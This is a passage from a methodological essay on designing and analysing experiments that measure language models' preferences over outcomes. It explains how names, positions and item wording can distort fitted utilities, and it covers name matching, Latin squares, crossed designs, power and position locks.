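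Studies of longer texts give the conjecture some support. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that models preferred résumés they had written themselves over those written by people or other models. By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reanalysed an earlier set of choices, found no detectable extra preference in any model for its own text. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If models share a taste in names as well, Claude might favour Aris Thorne as much as Elena Vasquez.

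There is only weak evidence that familiarity is the cause. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), models that judged pairs of answers leaned only slightly towards the text they found more predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still favoured their own answers when all the answers compared were highly predictable, so something besides familiarity was involved. In *Characterizing Bias* (2025), models chose among 20 Chinese names, and the names of two celebrities gained no advantage. One model picked each of them less than 1% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if all names were equally likely.

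Names can still differ in how a model processes them. Models read text in tokens, and a common name like Emily may be one token while Emilee is two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, matched 200 pairs of such names on demographic group, frequency and length. Inside the models they examined, the two kinds of name differed in how strongly they activated ideas such as competence or medical concern. Unmeasured differences in training text could explain this, and the study did not measure preferences between outcomes. But it shows how an effect of familiarity could be mistaken for an effect of demographic group. Among fairly common names, 47% of those associated with White Americans were a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers tested, compared with 18% of those associated with Black Americans.

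The names could also have the opposite effect. Hundreds of web pages now present Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as experts in various fields, and a model that has learned to associate such names with invented people may treat outcomes for people with those names as fiction.

A direct test would pair each drafting model with each choosing model. If Claude favours the name Elena Vasquez over a matched Hispanic name that it rarely writes, and Gemini does not, the preference probably comes from Claude's own naming habits.

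### Auditing a drafted set

A researcher can check a drafted set before collecting any choices. The first step is to list every name with the number of times it occurs. The repetition measure of Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarizes the list:

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of people with name i, and N is the number of named people. Voss's developers score 1 and the plumbers score 0.05. A low score suggests that the model isn't overusing particular names, but, as the plumbers show, the names may still favor one demographic group.

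The next step is to code the group that each name signals, with separate codes for the first name and the surname, because the two can signal different groups, as in Marcus Chen. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) lists a Marcus among its Black names and a Chen among its Asian names. For names that several groups share, Shieh and colleagues used fractions based on voters' self-reported race, so each Maria counted as 72% Latina.

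A language model can do much of this coding. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Flash classified recombined names at least as accurately as real voters' names. But each recombined name paired a first name and a surname from the same racial category, so the result does not cover mixed cases like Marcus Chen, which a person should review.

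The last step is to cross-tabulate group with outcome type and severity. Here is an invented set with 140 named people:

| Group signalled | Promotion | Recovery from minor illness | Recovery from life-threatening illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| White | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Arab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

East Asian names make up 50% of the promotions and 10% of the recoveries from life-threatening illness, while Hispanic names make up 10% and 60%. If the model ignored names and the three types of outcome had utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 2, the average utility would still be 1.36 for outcomes with Hispanic names and 0.43 for those with East Asian names. This gap of 0.93 would not reflect how the model values either group.

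Comparing groups within each column removes this gap, but the comparison for life-threatening illness then depends on only four East Asian patients. No comparison is possible for the empty row. Empty rows are a realistic worry because *The Personality Trap* (2026) found no Muslims or Jews among the personas that several older models wrote without demographic instructions.

The table should also have a row for unnamed people. If the model names patients who recover from cancer but writes "a patient" for those who recover from a cold, severity is also confounded with vividness. When an outcome mentions two people, the researcher should record which one benefits, because even in a set with equal numbers of Sarahs and Marias, every Sarah could be the doctor and every Maria the patient.

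## Choosing, balancing and randomizing names

When names correlate with roles in a drafted set, the simplest fix is to delete the names and assign new ones. Which names to use and where to put them depends on how the fitted utilities will be used.

A researcher measuring the vividness effect needs an anonymous version of each outcome, and names from several groups so that no single group's effect is mistaken for vividness. A researcher measuring the group effect needs names from different groups that are alike in other respects. Someone who only wants to know how a model ranks a cure against a scholarship needs neither, as long as the names affect both outcomes equally. These aims conflict because, for example, writing "a patient" everywhere works for ranking outcomes but makes the other two effects impossible to measure.

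### Selecting matched names

Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings that researchers can use to match names. Their respondents judged the race of 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and rated 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal traits. The trait ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Two carelessly chosen names can therefore differ in much more than race, but the variation also lets researchers look for names from different groups with similar trait ratings.

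Lukk used these ratings to choose the names for FairFund-Bench, the set of aid appeals:

1. Start with the 533 combinations of first name and surname that respondents had rated as whole names.
2. Keep the 124 with complete ratings for race, gender, competence and hardworkingness.
3. Drop any name whose surname suggests a different race from the full name, or whose leading race beat the runner-up by less than 0.25. This left 84.
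4. Within each of the eight combinations of race and gender, calculate |competence − 3.26| + |hardworkingness − 3.32| for every name and keep the five lowest. The two constants are the averages of the 84 names on a scale from 1 to 5.

The 40 remaining names include Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. Average perceived competence ranges from 3.20 to 3.33 across the four racial groups, and average perceived hardworkingness from 3.25 to 3.34. The 0.13-point gap in competence could produce a contrast of 0.30 in fitted utility only if each point of competence were worth 2.3 units of utility, which is implausibly high. Perceived competence could therefore hardly explain such a contrast, provided the names have the same associations in the model as they do for people.

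Other studies chose names by how clearly they signal a group. *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, a survey experiment on scarce medical resources, asked 100 Americans to guess the race and gender behind 31 names. It used 24 of the names, each of which at least 80% of respondents had classified correctly. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* selected the 200 most distinctive first names. It used a text-embedding model, which represents words as lists of numbers, to score how much closer each name was to its own group than to the next-closest one.

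Distinctive names make a model more likely to recognize the group, which keeps the contrast from shrinking towards zero. But they may also be extreme in class or perceived foreignness. A researcher who wants names that are both recognizable and matched could first set a minimum for recognition, then match among the names that meet it, as Lukk did.

### What matching leaves unmatched

Age is the most obvious omission from Lukk's procedure. Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal an age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as black. The perceived ages also matched the true average birth years poorly, so birth records cannot fully correct the problem. Stating that every patient is 40 should help, although that age may look odd next to a name that suggests a 75-year-old.

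Names also affect perceived citizenship. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) collected more than 44,000 judgements of 600 full names for *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to see people as US citizens if they had Hispanic names rather than White names. They were more likely to see people with Asian surnames as citizens if their first names were English rather than Asian.

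Lukk's list contains several names of that mixed kind, such as Kevin Chen, Michael Tran and Jennifer Garcia. They illustrate how matching can favor names that are less typical of a group. If people rate most names from a group below the overall average for competence, the names that remain after matching will be exceptions within the group. A comparison of Kevin Chen with Kevin O'Brien may then be weak evidence of how a model would treat Tuan Nguyen.

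This drawback is acceptable in a test of whether ethnicity itself matters, but forecasting how a hospital's model will treat its patients requires a random sample of the patients' actual names. Running both sets gives two contrasts, and the difference between them is a rough measure of how much the unmatched signals contribute.

The groups can also be too broad. Lukk's Asian names include Gurdeep Singh, Sun Park and Tuan Nguyen, which suggest roots in India, Korea and Vietnam, so averaging over them could hide opposite effects. The list has no Arab names, so a researcher who wants others to use alongside Fatima Hassan has to collect new ratings. For outcomes written in German, *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics of a Representative Set* provides ratings of 2,000 first names, including their perceived foreign origin and the religiousness, age and competence that people associate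 with them.

All these ratings come from people, and a model may associate different things with the same names. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) describes a pretest in which language models rated 80 names for ethnic background, gender, age and social class, using eight response formats. The models generally agreed with human ratings most on gender. One Dutch model, GEITje-7B-ultra, barely distinguished the names, and its ethnicity ratings correlated negatively with the human ones (−0.71).

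The researchers excluded that model. A study of utilities could instead match names on each model's own ratings, collected in separate conversations so that the ratings cannot influence the choices. This improves the estimate for each model but makes models harder to compare, because each would have a different list of names. A shared list limited to names that every model classifies correctly is a reasonable compromise.

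### Comparing the remedies

Once the names are chosen, several methods can keep their effects out of the comparison between outcomes:

| Remedy | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No names | All effects of names | The model may still assume a default patient |
| Placeholders such as "Patient K" | Most group signals | Little vividness, and the text resembles an exercise |
| One name in both outcomes | Any effect that is the same for both | The model may imagine one person facing two fates |
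| Two names from one group | Vividness and group effects | Class, age and quirks remain |
| Every name with every outcome | Any link between names and outcomes | The number of items multiplies |
| A random name for each answer | Any systematic link, on average | Extra noise, which flattens choices |
| Latin-square placement | Links among names, outcomes and positions | It averages over interactions |

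Using one name in both outcomes is attractive because the terms cancel. If V, G, S, Q and I are the same for a cure and a scholarship, then

(β_cure + V + G + S + Q + I) − (β_scholarship + V + G + S + Q + I) = β_cure − β_scholarship

Using the same name in both options cancels the name's effect, even if the name changes from one question to the next. However, choosing between "Fatima Hassan is cured" and "Fatima Hassan wins a scholarship" then becomes a question about what is best for one woman, and a model might reason that she cannot study while she is ill. The method also doesn't work when one of the options has no name in it, such as a kayak.

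Using two different names from the same group avoids implying that both options describe one person. Such pairs are even more useful as a placebo. If a model consistently prefers curing Emily Clark to curing another woman with a matched English name, the preference must come from other signals and quirks of the names. The typical size of these within-group preferences is a benchmark for judging differences between groups.

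In a forced choice between options A and B, placeholder names are safer with letters from elsewhere in the alphabet. If option B describes "Patient A", the model could confuse the patient's letter with the option's.

Researchers can combine any name-based remedy with stated facts about the person. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* describes how audit researchers give the same additional information in every condition. In one experiment, letters to state legislators stated the sender's party, so that legislators had less need to infer it from the sender's race. Similarly, a study of patients can state the same occupation in every version, and should include it in the anonymous one. Otherwise, comparing an anonymous patient with a named teacher would mix the effect of the name with the effect of being a teacher.

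### Placing names with a Latin square

A single disguised comparison cannot reveal whether the names or the other content mattered. Lukk's solution comes from agricultural field trials, where researchers use a Latin square to spread treatments evenly over rows and columns. For comparisons of race, each set of four appeals follows one row of this arrangement:

| Set | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
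|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, situation 1 | Black, situation 2 | Hispanic, situation 3 | Asian, situation 4 |
| 2 | Black, situation 3 | White, situation 4 | Asian, situation 1 | Hispanic, situation 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, situation 4 | Asian, situation 3 | White, situation 2 | Black, situation 1 |
| 4 | Asian, situation 2 | Hispanic, situation 1 | Black, situation 4 | White, situation 3 |

Every group appears once in each position and once with each situation, and every situation appears once in each position. As a result, no group can benefit more than another from a sympathetic situation or a favourable position.

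A forced choice has only two positions, so four questions are enough to balance two names, two outcomes and two positions. Let d be the advantage of a cure over a scholarship, n the advantage of Fatima's name over Emily's, and p the advantage of being option A, all in units of the noise scale. The shares in the last column assume d = 0.5, n = 0.2 and p = 0.8.

| Option A | Option B | Advantage of A | Model chooses A |
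|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima is cured | Emily wins a scholarship | d + n + p | 93% |
| Emily is cured | Fatima wins a scholarship | d − n + p | 86% |
| Emily wins a scholarship | Fatima is cured | −d − n + p | 54% |
| Fatima wins a scholarship | Emily is cured | −d + n + p | 69% |

To recover the name effect, the researcher converts each share back into an advantage with the inverse of Φ. They then add the advantages for the two questions where Fatima is in option A, subtract the other two, and divide by four. The terms d and p cancel, leaving n.

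These questions cannot show whether Fatima's name raises the value of both outcomes equally. If it raised the cure by 0.4 and the scholarship by nothing, the calculation would still give 0.2. Detecting such an interaction requires comparing names with the outcome held fixed, or comparing each named version with a third outcome.

### A crossed experiment

Take 12 outcomes that happen to one person, six good ones such as recovering from pneumonia and six bad ones such as losing a home. Choose four groups, such as Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and write each outcome in nine versions:

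- one anonymous version, such as "a 40-year-old patient is cured"
- four labelled versions, such as "a 40-year-old Black woman is cured"
- four named versions, each with a name from one of the groups and the same age.

The easiest approach is to write the labelled versions first and then replace the labels with names. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* recommends this order for test questions about bias.

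Adding 12 sums of money as anchors provides a check on the fit, because a model should prefer larger sums to smaller ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used a similar check, testing whether the fitted utilities rose with the number of people saved when their religion or country stayed the same.

This makes 12 × 9 + 12 = 120 items and 7,140 pairs. Each named version is one item, but for every answer a program fills in the next name from a shuffled list of 40 for that group. With 20 answers per pair, half in each order, the experiment needs 142,800 answers, about 40% more than the 102,960 that *How AI Systems Think About Education* reports for a fit to 144 outcomes. Each name would appear about 714 times, or 60 times per outcome.

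Only 432 of the pairs, about 6%, are transparent comparisons, which compare two versions of the same outcome. A researcher can fit the utilities with and without these pairs to see whether the contrasts change. Asking about every pair also avoids adaptive sampling, which would sample the transparent pairs more often.

All 120 items belong in a single fit. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) notes that each Thurstonian fit has its own arbitrary zero point and unit. Utilities for an anonymous version from one fit and a named version from another therefore can't be compared directly.

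The joint fit then gives these contrasts:

| Contrast | What it estimates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Named A − named B | Group effect as names convey it | The model recognizes both groups, the names match in other signals, and vividness is the same for both |
| Label A − label B | Group effect as labels convey it | The wording is neutral, and labels do not prompt guarded answers |
| Named − anonymous, averaged over groups | Vividness effect | The default patient has the average group effect, and other signals average out |
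| Named − labelled, averaged over groups | Vividness that a name adds to a label | Names and labels convey the same groups equally well |
| One outcome − another, averaged over names | Difference between the outcomes alone | Every name appears equally often with both |

A name's effect on utility needs separate averages for good and bad outcomes. If a model's choices give more weight to the welfare of a person with a certain name, the name should raise the utility of a recovery and lower the utility of losing a home, and these effects would cancel in an overall average. A model could also favour any option that contains the name, which would raise both utilities. If a name shifts the utility of good outcomes by 0.3 and of bad ones by −0.1, the extra weight on welfare accounts for half the difference, 0.2, and the preference for options with that name accounts for half the sum, 0.1.

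The name contrast can differ from the label contrast because vividness interacts with group, but also because the model recognizes only some of the names or because labels make its answers more guarded. A version with both cues, such as "Aisha Washington, a 40-year-old Black woman, is cured", helps rule out the last two explanations, since its label states the group and should prompt as much caution as a label alone. Subtracting the label contrast from this version's contrast therefore leaves the effects of the names' other signals, the quirks of individual names, and the interaction of vividness with group. Adding this version for all outcomes and groups would nearly double the number of pairs, to 14,028, so a researcher might use it for only a few outcomes.

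As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fully crossed names with outcomes and fitted utilities to the choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits utilities, presenting options in both orders and using a median of about 9,100 questions per fit, but its outcomes about people state a religion or country and contain no personal names. FairFund-Bench crosses groups of names with situations, but it collects ratings, ranks and dollar amounts.

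### How many names are enough

Suppose that the fitted utilities of names within a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, twice the figure in the earlier example. With m names per group, the names then add a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/m) to a group contrast, however many answers the researcher collects. This puts a ceiling on the probability of detecting a real difference, here a contrast of 0.30 tested at the 5% level:

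| Names per group | Standard error from names | Highest possible chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.190 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.134 | 61% |
| 16 | 0.106 | 81% |
| 40 | 0.067 | 99% |

*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows the same principle in psychology. When every participant responds to the same sample of stimuli, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low.

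Smaller contrasts require many more names. A researcher would need 49 names per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.17 gap implied by Rozado's hiring experiment, and 882 per group for the 0.04 gap implied by Lukk's rankings. Matching reduces these numbers if it makes the names within a group more alike, since halving the standard deviation cuts the required number to a quarter.

*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) argues against this emphasis on large numbers. It says the purpose of using several stimuli is to check that an effect has the cause the researcher thinks it has, and that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough. The results for each stimulus then matter more than the average. One example is an experiment on whether students choose a partner more often when the partner's photograph shows an expansive pose. The average effect for Black partners was close to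 zero (23% against 22%), but the pose changed individual partners' selection rates by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and one man's rate fell from 47% to 13%.

The two positions concern different claims. The standard error above applies to a claim about all the names in the population from which the researcher drew a sample. A claim about five particular names has no such error, but it doesn't extend to other names. Most readers will take a result about "Black names" as a general one, so the larger sample is safer. Plotting the utility of every name needs no extra data and would show whether a contrast depends on only two or three of them.

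A long list of names is less useful if the names resemble each other. Simonsohn's *LinkedOut* (2025) examines a LinkedIn experiment that used 197 pairs of computer-generated photographs, each pair showing a Black and a White version of a man. Profiles with White faces had a 3-point higher acceptance rate, and this gap varied between pairs no more than chance would predict. The faces looked so similar that Simonsohn doubted whether the study had many meaningfully different pairs.

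The same problem affects full names that share a first name or surname. Lukk's ten Black names contain eight first names but only two surnames, Washington (six times) and Jefferson (four times). If first names and surnames contribute equally to the variation, these ten names are as informative as three with no parts in common. The 100 names that Crabtree and colleagues list for each main group combine ten first names with ten surnames, so they count as ten under the same assumption. A researcher who wants the equivalent of 40 independent names therefore needs about 40 first names and 40 surnames in each group.

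*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* proposes choosing stimuli by stratified sampling with a documented, repeatable procedure. For names, this could mean dividing each demographic group's names by perceived age and class, then drawing the same number from each subgroup. The procedure also keeps researchers from picking, perhaps unconsciously, the names most likely to produce the result they expect.

### Names as random effects

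If names vary between answers and the fitted model ignores them, their effects become noise. Suppose that two outcomes have average utilities 0.5 apart and that each has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise scale is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71, so the better outcome is chosen Φ(0.5/0.71), or 76%, of the time. If both outcomes also have random names whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise scale rises to √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1, and the better outcome is chosen 69% of the time.

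If every outcome in the set has a random name from equally varied lists, all gaps shrink in the same proportion, so the ranking does not change. Exchange rates do not change either, because δ and the slope a shrink together. In the crossed experiment, however, only some versions have names. If the researcher fixes the same noise for all items, the gap of 0.5 is measured as 0.5 between two anonymous versions but as 0.35 between two named ones. It would look as if naming patients made the model care less about what happens to them. Estimating a separate σ for each item prevents this error, because the fit can assign the extra variation to the named items.

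Even that is exact only if the name effects follow a normal distribution. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) points out that a mixture of Thurstonian choosers need not itself be Thurstonian. For example, if 39 names have no effect and the fortieth belongs to a celebrity and adds 3, no single σ describes the result well.

It is better to include the names in the model. For outcome x with name j against outcome y with name k, the probability of choosing x becomes

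P = Φ((μx + uj − μy − uk ± π) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here uj and uk are the effects of the two names, and π is the advantage of being option A, added when x is option A and subtracted when it is not. Anonymous and labelled versions have no u. Each outcome and version has its own average μ, so μ includes the group effect, and each u measures how far a name departs from its group's average.

Treating the name as a random effect assumes that the values of u within a group come from a normal distribution with mean zero and spread τ, which the fit estimates from the data. This moves the estimates for names with few or erratic answers closer to zero, which keeps a chance run of similar answers from looking like a strong preference. The estimated τ replaces the invented 0.3 in the standard error calculation. With only five names per group, that estimate would be very uncertain, which is another reason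 to use more names.

A researcher can also try to explain the name effects by adding perceived age and class to the equation above, which would show how much of each u comes from those signals and how much is specific to the name. Bhetwal and colleagues modelled each choice with the differences between the two names in gender, age, popularity and race, along with a term for the sentence. Their model also includes the sum of each attribute over the two names, which can reveal whether position bias changes when, for example, both names are old-fashioned. In the crossed experiment, π could also differ between transparent and disguised pairs, so it is worth estimating separately for each.

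A name's effect may also depend on the outcome. For example, a name that sounds old may matter more for a scholarship than for a cure. A second random effect, with a value for each combination of name and outcome, allows for this. Sixty answers per combination should be enough to estimate the overall size of this effect, but not its value for each combination.

The best test of the finished model is to hold out names instead of pairs. If a model fitted to 30 names per group predicts the group contrast for the other ten, the contrast is unlikely to depend on a few unusual names.

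### Balancing positions without hiding a lock

Showing every pair in both orders prevents position bias from favouring one group. Researchers often then average the two orders, which can make real effects look smaller. In the four-question example, the averages are 70% for Fatima's cure over Emily's scholarship and 59% for Emily's cure over Fatima's scholarship. A researcher who converts these averages into utilities would estimate the name effect at 0.15 when it is 0.2. Including π in the fit avoids this underestimate.

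If a model's position bias is strong enough, averaging its answers over both option orders cannot recover its preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, mostly in Korean, and collected 20 answers in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, which averages to an even split between the two options. Won and colleagues call this a position lock.

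How often a model locks onto one answer letter, regardless of the order of the options, depends on how researchers access it and whether it can reason. Through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, Opus gave the same majority letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. This fell to 39% through the direct API and to 22% with reasoning enabled. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning, and its apparent decisiveness rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (even splits) to 1 (unanimous choices). Won and colleagues conclude only that the earlier near-neutral scores were uninterpretable, and do not regard the answers with reasoning as the models' true values.

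Some pairs will appear locked by chance. A model that answers at random 20 times in each order will split 10 to 10 in 17.6% of cases, so it has a majority letter in both orders with probability 0.824², or 0.679. The two letters match half the time, so the pair appears locked with probability 0.339. With ten answers per order, as in the crossed experiment, that probability is 0.284. A completely indifferent model would therefore appear locked on about 123 of the 432 transparent pairs, and only a clearly higher number is evidence of a lock.

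Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items beside any measure of how decisive a model is, and analysing the unlocked items separately. Studies of names should report this share, and the refusal rate, for each type of comparison. If the model locks on transparent pairs but not on disguised ones, a name effect of zero in the transparent pairs is not evidence of impartiality. Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 attempts (10.3%) through the direct interface and in none through the command-line program. It might refuse more often when two named patients differ only in ethnicity.

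Researchers still disagree about what a lock means. Mazeika and colleagues treat a constant "A" as a sign of indifference, which is quite plausible for two equally deserving patients, because the model has to break the tie somehow. Won and colleagues treat it as a failure to measure anything.

Changing the stakes can help decide between these readings, as it did when Mazeika and colleagues varied the sum of money offered against a car. Suppose a model answers "A" in both orders when Fatima Hassan and Emily Clark would each gain ten healthy years. The researcher keeps the gain in option A at ten years and raises the gain in option B until the answer changes. If it never changes, the model is ignoring the content. If it changes at 14 years when Emily is in option B but at 11 when Fatima is, the position effect was hiding a preference for Fatima. Assuming utility is logarithmic in years, with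 the same slope for both women, the position effect cancels, and a year for Fatima is worth √(14/11), or about 1.13, years for Emily.
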